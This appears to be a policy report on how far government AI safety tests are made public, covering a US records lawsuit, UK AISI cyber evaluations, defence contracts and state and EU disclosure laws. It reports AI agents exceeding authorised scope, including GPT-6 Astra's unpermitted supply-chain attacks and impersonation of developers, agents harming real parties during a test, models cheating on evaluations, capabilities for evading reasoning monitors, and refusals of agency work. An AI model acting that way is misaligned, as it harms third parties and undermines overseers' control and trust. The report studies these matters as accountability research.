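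### Secret rules against grave harm

The group argues that the framework should be published because people have to make decisions under rules they can't read. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that check AI systems, said in his statement to the court that investors can put a price on burdensome rules but not on unknowable ones. Josh Becker, a California state senator, said his legislature could not fit its AI standards to a federal framework that no member was allowed to see. These are good reasons to publish, although an investor's claim that secrecy has stopped new companies from forming is hard to check.

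The public benefit of disclosure can help a requester get faster treatment, but in court it does not override any of the four exemptions that ONCD claimed. If officials have properly classified a paragraph, a judge can't order its release just because state legislators need it. The complaint's warning about secret rules is a stronger argument against Exemption 5, because courts applying that exemption distinguish between advice and adopted policy.

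The government's argument about harm is also a weak reason to withhold the procedures the group requested. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* reported the White House's view that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to remain secret and that security tests could contain classified information. Those concerns strongly support withholding the benchmark, which the group never requested.

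### What a court could order

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions when it reported on the letter in November. A judge who takes up the dispute will decide it afresh, and the government will have to justify each exemption it claims, although judges usually defer to officials on national security. The judge could ask for a more detailed index or sworn explanations, order a better search for the GOLD EAGLE terms, or read the records in private. Reading the records would take little time because there are only 60 pages, and it would probably be the best way to test ONCD's claim that no part of them can be separated out for release.

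The judge could then order the release of records in full or in part. Judging from the index alone, the group seems most likely to obtain the procedural parts of the framework, unless the presidential privilege covers them. The government will probably withhold the legal discussion in the draft order and many of the partners' names.

Even a successful lawsuit can be slow. In a case filed in 2022, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado was still considering parts of eight pages of Justice Department emails after the department's last release in May 2025. The court had paused the case for about eight months at the parties' request, but even without that pause, the delay would be long enough for developers to release and replace several generations of AI models.

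The Act also doesn't cover the president's immediate staff. The Super Intelligence Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so its records may be harder to obtain than ONCD's. Requests for NSA records have to go to the NSA, which was not among the four agencies.

Requiring the government to publish the framework without waiting for a request would avoid much of this. The Act already tells agencies to publish policy statements they have adopted, but the government can dispute whether a voluntary framework counts as one. Congress could specify that it does, and require officials to put any classified material in a separate annex.

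## What the UK AI Security Institute publishes and withholds

Since June 2026, when officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has probably been the best government source of test results on new American models. It has published success rates, numbers of attempts and some of its mistakes. But no British law gives the institute a right to access models or requires it to report on them. The public depends on what American companies give the institute and what it then publishes. For a few weeks in autumn 2026, the public also depended on the White House.

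### Access by agreement

UK AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so the government cannot turn to a domestic company if an American one refuses.

Developers benefit in return. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI said that its work with the two institutes, including joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse, had made its products more secure.

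Some documents on the institute's arrangements with developers are public. The British government published a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025 that is, by its own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. UK AISI announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December and, in May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Such documents mostly list subjects for cooperation. The working terms that would help readers judge a test remain private, including how many days the institute gets, which version of the model it receives, whether the developer must switch off the safeguards, and whether the developer can delay a report.

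### Publication policy and freedom of information

In early papers on the institute, the government said the institute would publish selected results but withhold proprietary and security-sensitive information. It would also keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. On its blog, the institute now promises to share "many" of its tools and findings. Neither statement commits it to report every test or to explain why it has not reported one.

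An outsider can ask for more under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act covers government departments, and UK AISI is a directorate of the science department. Several exemptions could apply to its records:

- Information that would harm a company's commercial interests, national security or relations with another country is exempt, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.
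- The same balancing test applies to results that the department already plans to publish.
- Information that an outsider gave the department in confidence is exempt without that test. So is anything supplied by GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

The balancing test gives British requesters an argument unavailable to Protect Democracy in its American lawsuit. It could matter most for the access agreements. In 2006 a British tribunal held that a contract between a public body and a company is not normally information "obtained" from the company, because both sides agreed it. The department would therefore probably have to justify withholding an agreement under an exemption that weighs the public interest. A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner without going to court. Requests about the cyber tests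 would be harder to win, because the NCSC works closely with the institute on them.

### The April report on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its findings on the model's hacking ability the same month. The main test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

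The institute discloses in the report that the target was easy. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Because the institute published the number of attempts, readers can judge how reliable the result is. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version also finished a second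 simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done. The improvement is therefore probably real, though the doubling on the first test is weak evidence for it.

The institute has reported two different success rates for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks that each test a single skill. Its April report gave 73%, and its later report on GPT-5.5 gave 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute may have changed the tasks or added more attempts. The difference is small, but it changes which model ranks higher, because GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%.

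The institute described the simulated network in a separate paper, and the April report gives the computing budget for each model. The report does not disclose the network itself, transcripts of the attempts, whether Anthropic had switched off any safeguards, how long the testers had, or whether Anthropic saw a draft. The missing transcripts became more important in July, when UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that stumbles on an unintended shortcut can get the same score as one that carries out the attack, and an outsider could tell them apart only from the transcripts.

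### The September report on GPT-6 Astra

The institute's report of 28 September describes a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would act without permission. Testers gave the model a simulated security exercise and recorded whether it attacked software outside the scope of the exercise. They used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and no live systems were at risk.

In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also used fake identities to deceive simulated developers. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.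 After the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

An obvious objection is that the reply was ambiguous, since a human contractor might also take "use your best judgement" as a yes. The results with the rewritten instructions mostly answer this objection. They also suggest that much of the 29.2% came from unclear limits and a smaller part from ignoring clear ones.

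In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reported the opposite result from its own test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI had built that test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Both results may be correct, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of overreach and still commit another. The institute warned that testers have to look for failures that earlier models never showed. A customer who read only the launch post would have had no reason to expect the institute's result.

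Outside researchers could build a similar simulation from the published description, but they could not repeat the test on the same model because the public version of Astra has its safeguards on. They would also need transcripts to assess the main limitation the institute identified, which is that Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation. As a guide to Astra's behavior elsewhere, 29.2% may be too high if the model treated the situation as unreal, but it could equally be too low if the model treated it as a possible test and behaved better.

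### The test that fell on the first day

The institute spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. On 1 December it reported that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

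The institute also disclosed that a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. Unlike most of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, this error inflates the models' results. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the comparison between models still holds, but the claim that a model could break in from outside is weaker.

The technical report also includes caveats about the defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists disabled model safeguards, no human security team watching the network, and one Windows protection the testers had turned off because it worked badly with their equipment. Readers who know this can accept the result but still reject the headline that AI can break into any company.

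Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes the institute's post as saying that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". In context, the institute meant that a test shows the least a model can do and that better tools or a bigger budget might bring out more. It was not hinting at secret findings.

### What Inspect makes reproducible

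UK AISI released Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, as open source in 2024. Inspect sends a task to a model, gives the model tools, records what it does and scores the outcome. The institute later added dozens of ready-made tests and a toolkit for running AI agents in isolation. A university group can use these to run a public test the way the institute does and see whether it gets the same score. The group can also read the code to check, for example, whether a second model marks the answers.

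Researchers cannot use Inspect to reproduce a result that depends on private tasks, a private network or a model version that the developer no longer offers. A researcher who wanted to repeat the Zero Energy test would have the software and could probably afford the runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, so 12 runs would cost about $2,000. But the researcher would not have the network or a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards.

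The institute could lend the network to a few trusted laboratories, or publish it once models beat it every time. Keeping it secret quickly becomes less useful after that, although the old network might still help someone train a model to hack. OpenAI decides who can access the model without safeguards.

### Results that appear elsewhere, late or never

Some of the institute's findings reach the public only through the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that UK AISI ran to see how easily a monitor could follow Astra's thinking. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI uses other models to check that text for signs of misconduct. This monitoring works less well if a model can control what it writes or can reason without writing.

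In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra followed a rule about how to write its reasoning on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With no written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve problems that take about 4 minutes. The institute concluded that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does.

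The section also includes the institute's reservations. The institute had limited time and could not finish its tests of Astra as an agent, and Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome finding along with its caveats. But as of 25 November, UK AISI's own list of posts had no separate report on this work, so the public might never have heard of it if OpenAI had left the section out.

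The same list suggests that many tests get no report of their own. After the joint reports of late 2024, the institute's next report on the capabilities of a single new American model seems to have come 16 months later, on Mythos Preview. The institute was still testing models in between, since it had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some of that work appeared in studies of several models and in a *Frontier AI Trends Report* that drew on two years of tests.

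Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises the trends report. Testers could get round the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. Pooled results like these are useful to a minister who wants to know where the industry is heading, but less so to a hospital that is choosing between two products and needs to know which product's safeguards failed in minutes.

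Developers may also influence the reports that the institute does publish. Testers normally show a company a draft so that it can correct errors and point out trade secrets. This becomes a problem if the company can also soften a conclusion or delay publication until after a launch. The institute could settle most doubts by stating in each report who saw the draft and what changes they asked for. It should list politicians as well as companies. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the Prime Minister received the Zero Energy findings before publication and before a speech on keeping AI under human control.

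The best evidence of UK AISI's independence may be its disclosure in August 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests. The test compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. The institute published a technical account, then a post on its new security measures and another on why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The incident was embarrassing, and officials who wanted only good publicity would have had good reason to keep it quiet, although the people affected might have revealed it anyway.

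### The American request to test first

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had let no organisation outside the United States use the model. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

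Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which would refuse in October to release the framework for EO 14409. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

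A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the models went to partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* also quotes the official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The policy is consistent with the British tests of Astra only if American agencies had finished with Astra first, or if the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested. Outsiders could not check which was true, because the public learned of the policy from an unnamed official.

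The security argument justifies a short delay at most. A government that has just learned of a dangerous capability may reasonably want a few days to protect its own networks before more people handle the model, but Britain is a close ally whose testers had already worked with CAISI on joint reports. The public would lose a good deal from a long delay. American agencies could take up to 30 days under EO 14409 and publish nothing, and the British testers would get whatever time was left before release. Limited testing time, which the institute noted in the Astra card, would become more common.

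The request also meant the institute had to maintain good relations with the US government as well as with developers. If American officials control the order of testing, the institute could lose access over a British report that embarrasses one of their agencies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, had already warned after the June order that decisions about who may use these models were increasingly being made outside open politics.

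On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He warned that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any such outcome was.

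The Zero Energy results were better evidence of renewed access. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI said the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The results became public about two weeks after the model went on sale. As of 25 November, the institute had published no report on Gemini 4 Argon. Six weeks of silence may only mean that the work was unfinished, but without a deadline outsiders can't tell whether a report is delayed or will never appear.

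### Six answers for Britain

The public can often learn from the institute, a developer or a minister that a test took place, but there is no complete list. The rules are known only in outline because the working terms of access are private. For the 2026 cyber tests, the public can learn most of the method and the main results, though not the tasks or full transcripts. The tests' effects are much less clear. The NCSC used the Zero Energy results to urge British organisations to review their defences, and OpenAI said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards, but neither shows whether the institute's findings changed the model or its release.

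UK AISI gives the public an independent check on OpenAI's claims about Astra, which American readers currently cannot get from their own government. Nobody independent appears to have checked the institute's own tests. The NCSC reviewed the design of the Zero Energy test and the American security company SpecterOps helped build it, so neither is independent of the test.

A public register would fix the largest gap. For every model it receives, the institute could list the version, the dates of access, the subjects tested and whether the safeguards were on, with a link to the report or a written reason for not publishing one. It could hold back an entry until the model's release. Developers might offer fewer models, but recent experience suggests that the larger ones would accept a register. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of the unflattering report on its predecessor.

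## Classified defence contracts with AI developers

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys and tests frontier models. CAISI tests models under agreements that involve no purchase. Most of what the public knows about the department's tests comes from a lawsuit over one of its contracts, and the test results remain secret.

### Ceilings and actual spending

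In July 2025 the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) said the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", which means using AI agents for work ranging from combat to office administration.

A ceiling is the most the department may spend under an award. When the department announced OpenAI's award in June, it committed just under $2 million, Breaking Defense reported. *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in HigherGov's commercial database of government contracts, shows that the sum had barely changed by the end of March 2026, although the department had extended the work by a year to June 2027. The commitment was therefore about 1% of the ceiling. The department also pays for models in other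 ways. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists a separate $3.5 million award to OpenAI from US Cyber Command, and the department gets Claude through other companies' platforms.

In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Of the companies with 2025 awards, only Anthropic was missing. The agreements cover networks for secret data and what Breaking Defense called the most highly classified systems. The announcement describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" but gives no prices, contract terms or model names. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was also unclear how the department would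 use the tools.

### What OpenAI chose to publish

The full text of OpenAI's and Google's classified agreements is not public, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. But OpenAI released extracts from its own in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on 28 February. The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also says that it runs the models only in the cloud, controls their safeguards and keeps security-cleared staff involved. Two days later it added a passage that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought.

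OpenAI chose the extracts, so readers cannot check its summary against the rest of the contract. For example, OpenAI claims that the department must follow the surveillance and weapons policies in force at the time of the agreement, even if they later change. The published extract gives a date for the department's directive on testing autonomous weapons, but the ban on directing such weapons depends on what department policy "requires", without a date. If the department relaxed its policy on human control, the extract would not settle which version applied, though an unpublished clause might.

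OpenAI also said it had been assured that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. In May the department listed intelligence among the purposes of its classified-network agreements, including the one with OpenAI. OpenAI may have signed a new agreement that covers those agencies, or the old limit may still apply and "intelligence" may mean something narrower.

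### What the Anthropic lawsuit revealed

Anthropic's dispute with the department was also about "lawful" use. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions on Claude, and in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. Anthropic sued in California and Washington.

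The government filed its whole administrative record on the California court's public docket, and Anthropic added sworn statements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) draws on both and describes several facts about the department's use of Claude:

- Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security users. By January 2026 its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.
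- Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model after delivery.
- The department and cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for use. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
- The government's entire rationale for its actions was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the department's technology chief. The record did not discuss why the department's own tests would fail to catch the hidden biases that Michael feared.

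The account of the tests comes from an Anthropic executive, but the government did not dispute it and relied on it in its argument. The record also included months of emails in which Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the limits on Claude and exchanged draft contract language. If the government could put those emails on a public docket, it is hard to see why the final terms of similar contracts must all stay secret.

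| Question | The department's announcements | Company statements and the lawsuit | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a test take place? | Not stated | Yes, for Claude | Which other models the department tested |
| What were the rules? | "Lawful operational use" | Extracts from OpenAI's contract, and Anthropic's limits on use | The full contracts, and what result would fail a model |
| What was the method? | Not stated | An outline for Claude | The prompts and scoring |
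| What was the result? | Not stated | Only that the department had approved Claude | The scores |
| What followed? | The names of eight suppliers | Almost nothing | Whether tests led to changes |
| Did anyone independent check it? | Not stated | No sign of it, since the cloud companies that helped test Claude also supply it | Any internal review |

### Permission to publish

Defence contracts can stop researchers from publishing findings that are not classified. The department's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), include a standard clause on this. Under DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), "The Contractor shall not release to anyone outside the Contractor's organization any unclassified information" about the contract or a related programme. The clause makes exceptions in these cases:

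- The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, has approved the release in writing.
- The information is already public.
- Officials have determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, and it involves no "covered defense information". This is unclassified material, such as some military technical data, that contractors still have to protect.

The clause requires a contractor to ask for approval at least 10 business days before the planned release and to impose a similar rule on its subcontractors. It sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't require the officer to give a reason for refusing. A contractor that found a serious flaw in a model might therefore need permission from the office that bought the model to publish the finding.

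It is unclear whether the AI developers' agreements contain this clause. OpenAI's 2025 award is an "other transaction agreement", which most normal purchasing rules do not cover. The parties can still add the clause, as Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* shows for another defence agreement. OpenAI has published parts of its 2026 contract, so presumably either that contract lacks the clause or the department approved the release.

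Security clearances also restrict the people who know most about how the models behave. OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers may see a model fail in classified work but be unable to give the details to the colleagues who train the next model. The next model could then fail in the same way.

System cards are of limited help because they mostly describe commercial models. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The California judge attributed this to the agency's use of the commercial model rather than a specially tailored Claude Gov model. Refusal rates for commercial Claude are therefore a poor guide to those for Claude Gov, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a full system card for the government version.

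### National Security Decision Directive 189

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 took nearly the opposite approach to unclassified research. In the early 1980s officials worried that the Soviet bloc was using American technology to build up its armed forces, but a National Academy of Sciences study found that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the problem. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), therefore declared that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the research, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding funding. It may not restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it.

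Later administrations kept the policy. Rice (2001) confirmed in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* that it would remain in effect. The First Amendment Coalition reported that in 2010 the Defense Department again told its staff not to restrict fundamental research unless it was classified.

The directive would help a university team that has a defence grant to study why language models make mistakes, but it would do much less for the tests of Claude Gov. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and it excludes proprietary research and "product utilization", which seems to include checking a commercial model before putting it on a military network.

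The department could still use the directive to get some outside review. It could pay a university to study its testing methods on a public model, using no military data, and declare the project fundamental research at the start. The university could then publish any errors it found, and the department could correct its classified tests.

### Would a buyer test leniently?

A department that depends on a model has a reason not to test it thoroughly for faults. The Defense Department is adopting AI quickly, and said in May that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its unclassified AI platform in five months. Officials who promoted a model might not welcome a test that forced them to withdraw it.

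There is no public evidence that the department has tested any model leniently, though such evidence would be hard to find while the results are secret. The department has good reasons to be strict. Its own personnel may die if a model fails in combat. With eight suppliers, it can reject a model and still have others to use, and it says it wants to avoid depending on any one supplier. The department pays the developers, so it doesn't need their money as some private assessors do.

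I worry more that a buyer's tests are too narrow than that they are too lenient. A buyer wants to know whether a model does its job. The tests described in court imitate the department's own work, so Claude could pass all of them and still give dangerous help to a criminal.

### Did the department punish Anthropic?

The evidence that a government buyer may punish a developer is much stronger. On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Days before declaring the company a security risk, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude, on the grounds that the model was essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The judge thought neither the threat nor the email was consistent with a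 real fear of sabotage.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law did not require malicious intent. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation under its terms of use. The court found it reasonable to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

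Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said that AI three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He was right that testing one version can't show how the next will behave. But that is true of every developer's models, and the department can test each new Claude model before using it.

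The case is ongoing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The dispute is better evidence about contracts than about testing, because the department did not base the designation on its tests of Claude. It does show that favourable vetting gave Anthropic little protection. The department had cleared the company for top secret work after an 18-month review and had recorded no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March.

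The dispute may also have interrupted safety tests elsewhere in government. NNSA, which had tested Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic after the president's announcement. The court order does not specify whether the stop-work orders covered those tests. On 26 March the judge temporarily blocked the government's actions, but her order did not require agencies to resume work with Anthropic that they could lawfully end.

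Seventeen former national security officials have warned that the appeals ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that no company could promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Their argument also applies to test findings. Amodei had told the department that, judging by its training and testing, Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Another developer with the same evidence might now keep it to itself. However, OpenAI announced its own limits the day after Hegseth's declaration and said the department had accepted them.

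### Who can check the contracts

Spending databases helped outsiders see that the department had committed only about $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million award. They are much less useful for judging a test. The entry for that award describes the work in a few lines and doesn't name a model. It also lists Las Vegas as the place of performance, although most of the work is in the Washington area according to the department's announcement. Classified contracts may not appear in public databases.

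The department's inspector general can audit its contracts and read classified files, although the defence secretary can block an audit on national security grounds. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, can also examine classified work and often publishes an unclassified version of its report. Either office could check a sample of the department's model tests and tell the public whether the methods were sound.

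The intelligence and armed services committees in Congress can question officials in private, but they need accurate information to ask good questions. The law in the California case required Hegseth to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered before excluding Anthropic. He sent six identical letters that left this out. The failure became public because Anthropic had the money and legal standing to sue, which an outside researcher would usually lack.

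### Terms that could be public

The department could start by publishing the standard terms of its AI contracts, with prices and details of classified work removed. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer. Terms available to every competitor are hardly a trade secret. Publishing them would let readers check what a company says about the limits in its contract.

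The department could also publish a notice for each model it approves, like the page suggested for NNSA's tests, and name the organisations that ran the tests. An adversary might use these notices to work out which model to attack, so the department could delay them and not name the network. It has already named the eight companies.

The publication clause needs a different default. A contractor could publish its unclassified findings about a model unless officials objected within 30 days and gave a security reason in writing. The department would still have time to protect military information, but it could no longer suppress an embarrassing result by not replying.

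## State and EU laws that require publication but allow redaction

Laws passed in California, New York and Illinois require a large developer that releases a frontier model to publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risks and give a reason for anything it redacts. The European Union relies more on a regulator, which gets a full report in confidence while the public gets a summary. Legislators wrote these rules for companies' own tests, and the rules do little to make government tests public.

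### Who has to publish what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes significantly further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit.

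The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy most of the text of California's law. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

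The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models and document the results. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers that sign a voluntary code, whose safety chapter is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also commit to publishing a summary. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a developer following the code complies with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act, but it might be able to do so without publishing anything about its safety tests.

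| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 for new models |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a summary of risk tests and results at release | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report every year | Summaries of the framework and the model report, where "necessary" |
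| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and anything another law requires | The same | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer explain a redaction? | Yes, as far as the secret allows | The same | The same | The code does not require it |
| Who keeps the full text? | The developer, for 5 years | The same | The same, but longer for audit reports | The regulator gets the full report, and the developer keeps its documentation for 10 years |
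| What goes only to the authority | Incident reports within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same as New York | The full model report, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
| Can the public request those records? | No, they are exempt | No, they are exempt | No, they are exempt | Yes, but broad exceptions apply |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

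The states' public-records exemptions are broad, but two of them cite the wrong section. New York exempts reports on internal risks filed under section 1421, but developers file those reports under section 1422. Illinois exempts employee reports made under Section 30, but its whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A requester might try to exploit either mistake, though this would be difficult in New York because another clause requires officials to restrict access to the reports.

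All three states require reports of critical safety incidents, but the term normally covers only events involving death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. SB 53 would require a report of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents only if it fit one of these descriptions. The EU code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, with a five-day reporting deadline.

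### A dangerous finding under SB 53

Suppose a large developer in California tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Twenty people with no training in chemistry use the model to plan how to produce a toxin, and another 20 use only web search. Experts judge 12 of the first group's plans workable and 4 of the second group's.

At this stage the developer does not have to tell the public anything. The result is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. If the developer's staff are already using the model, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from that use, normally every three months. The summary might mention the toxin test, but that test mainly concerns what customers could do. The office must limit access to the summary, which is exempt from the state's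 public-records law.

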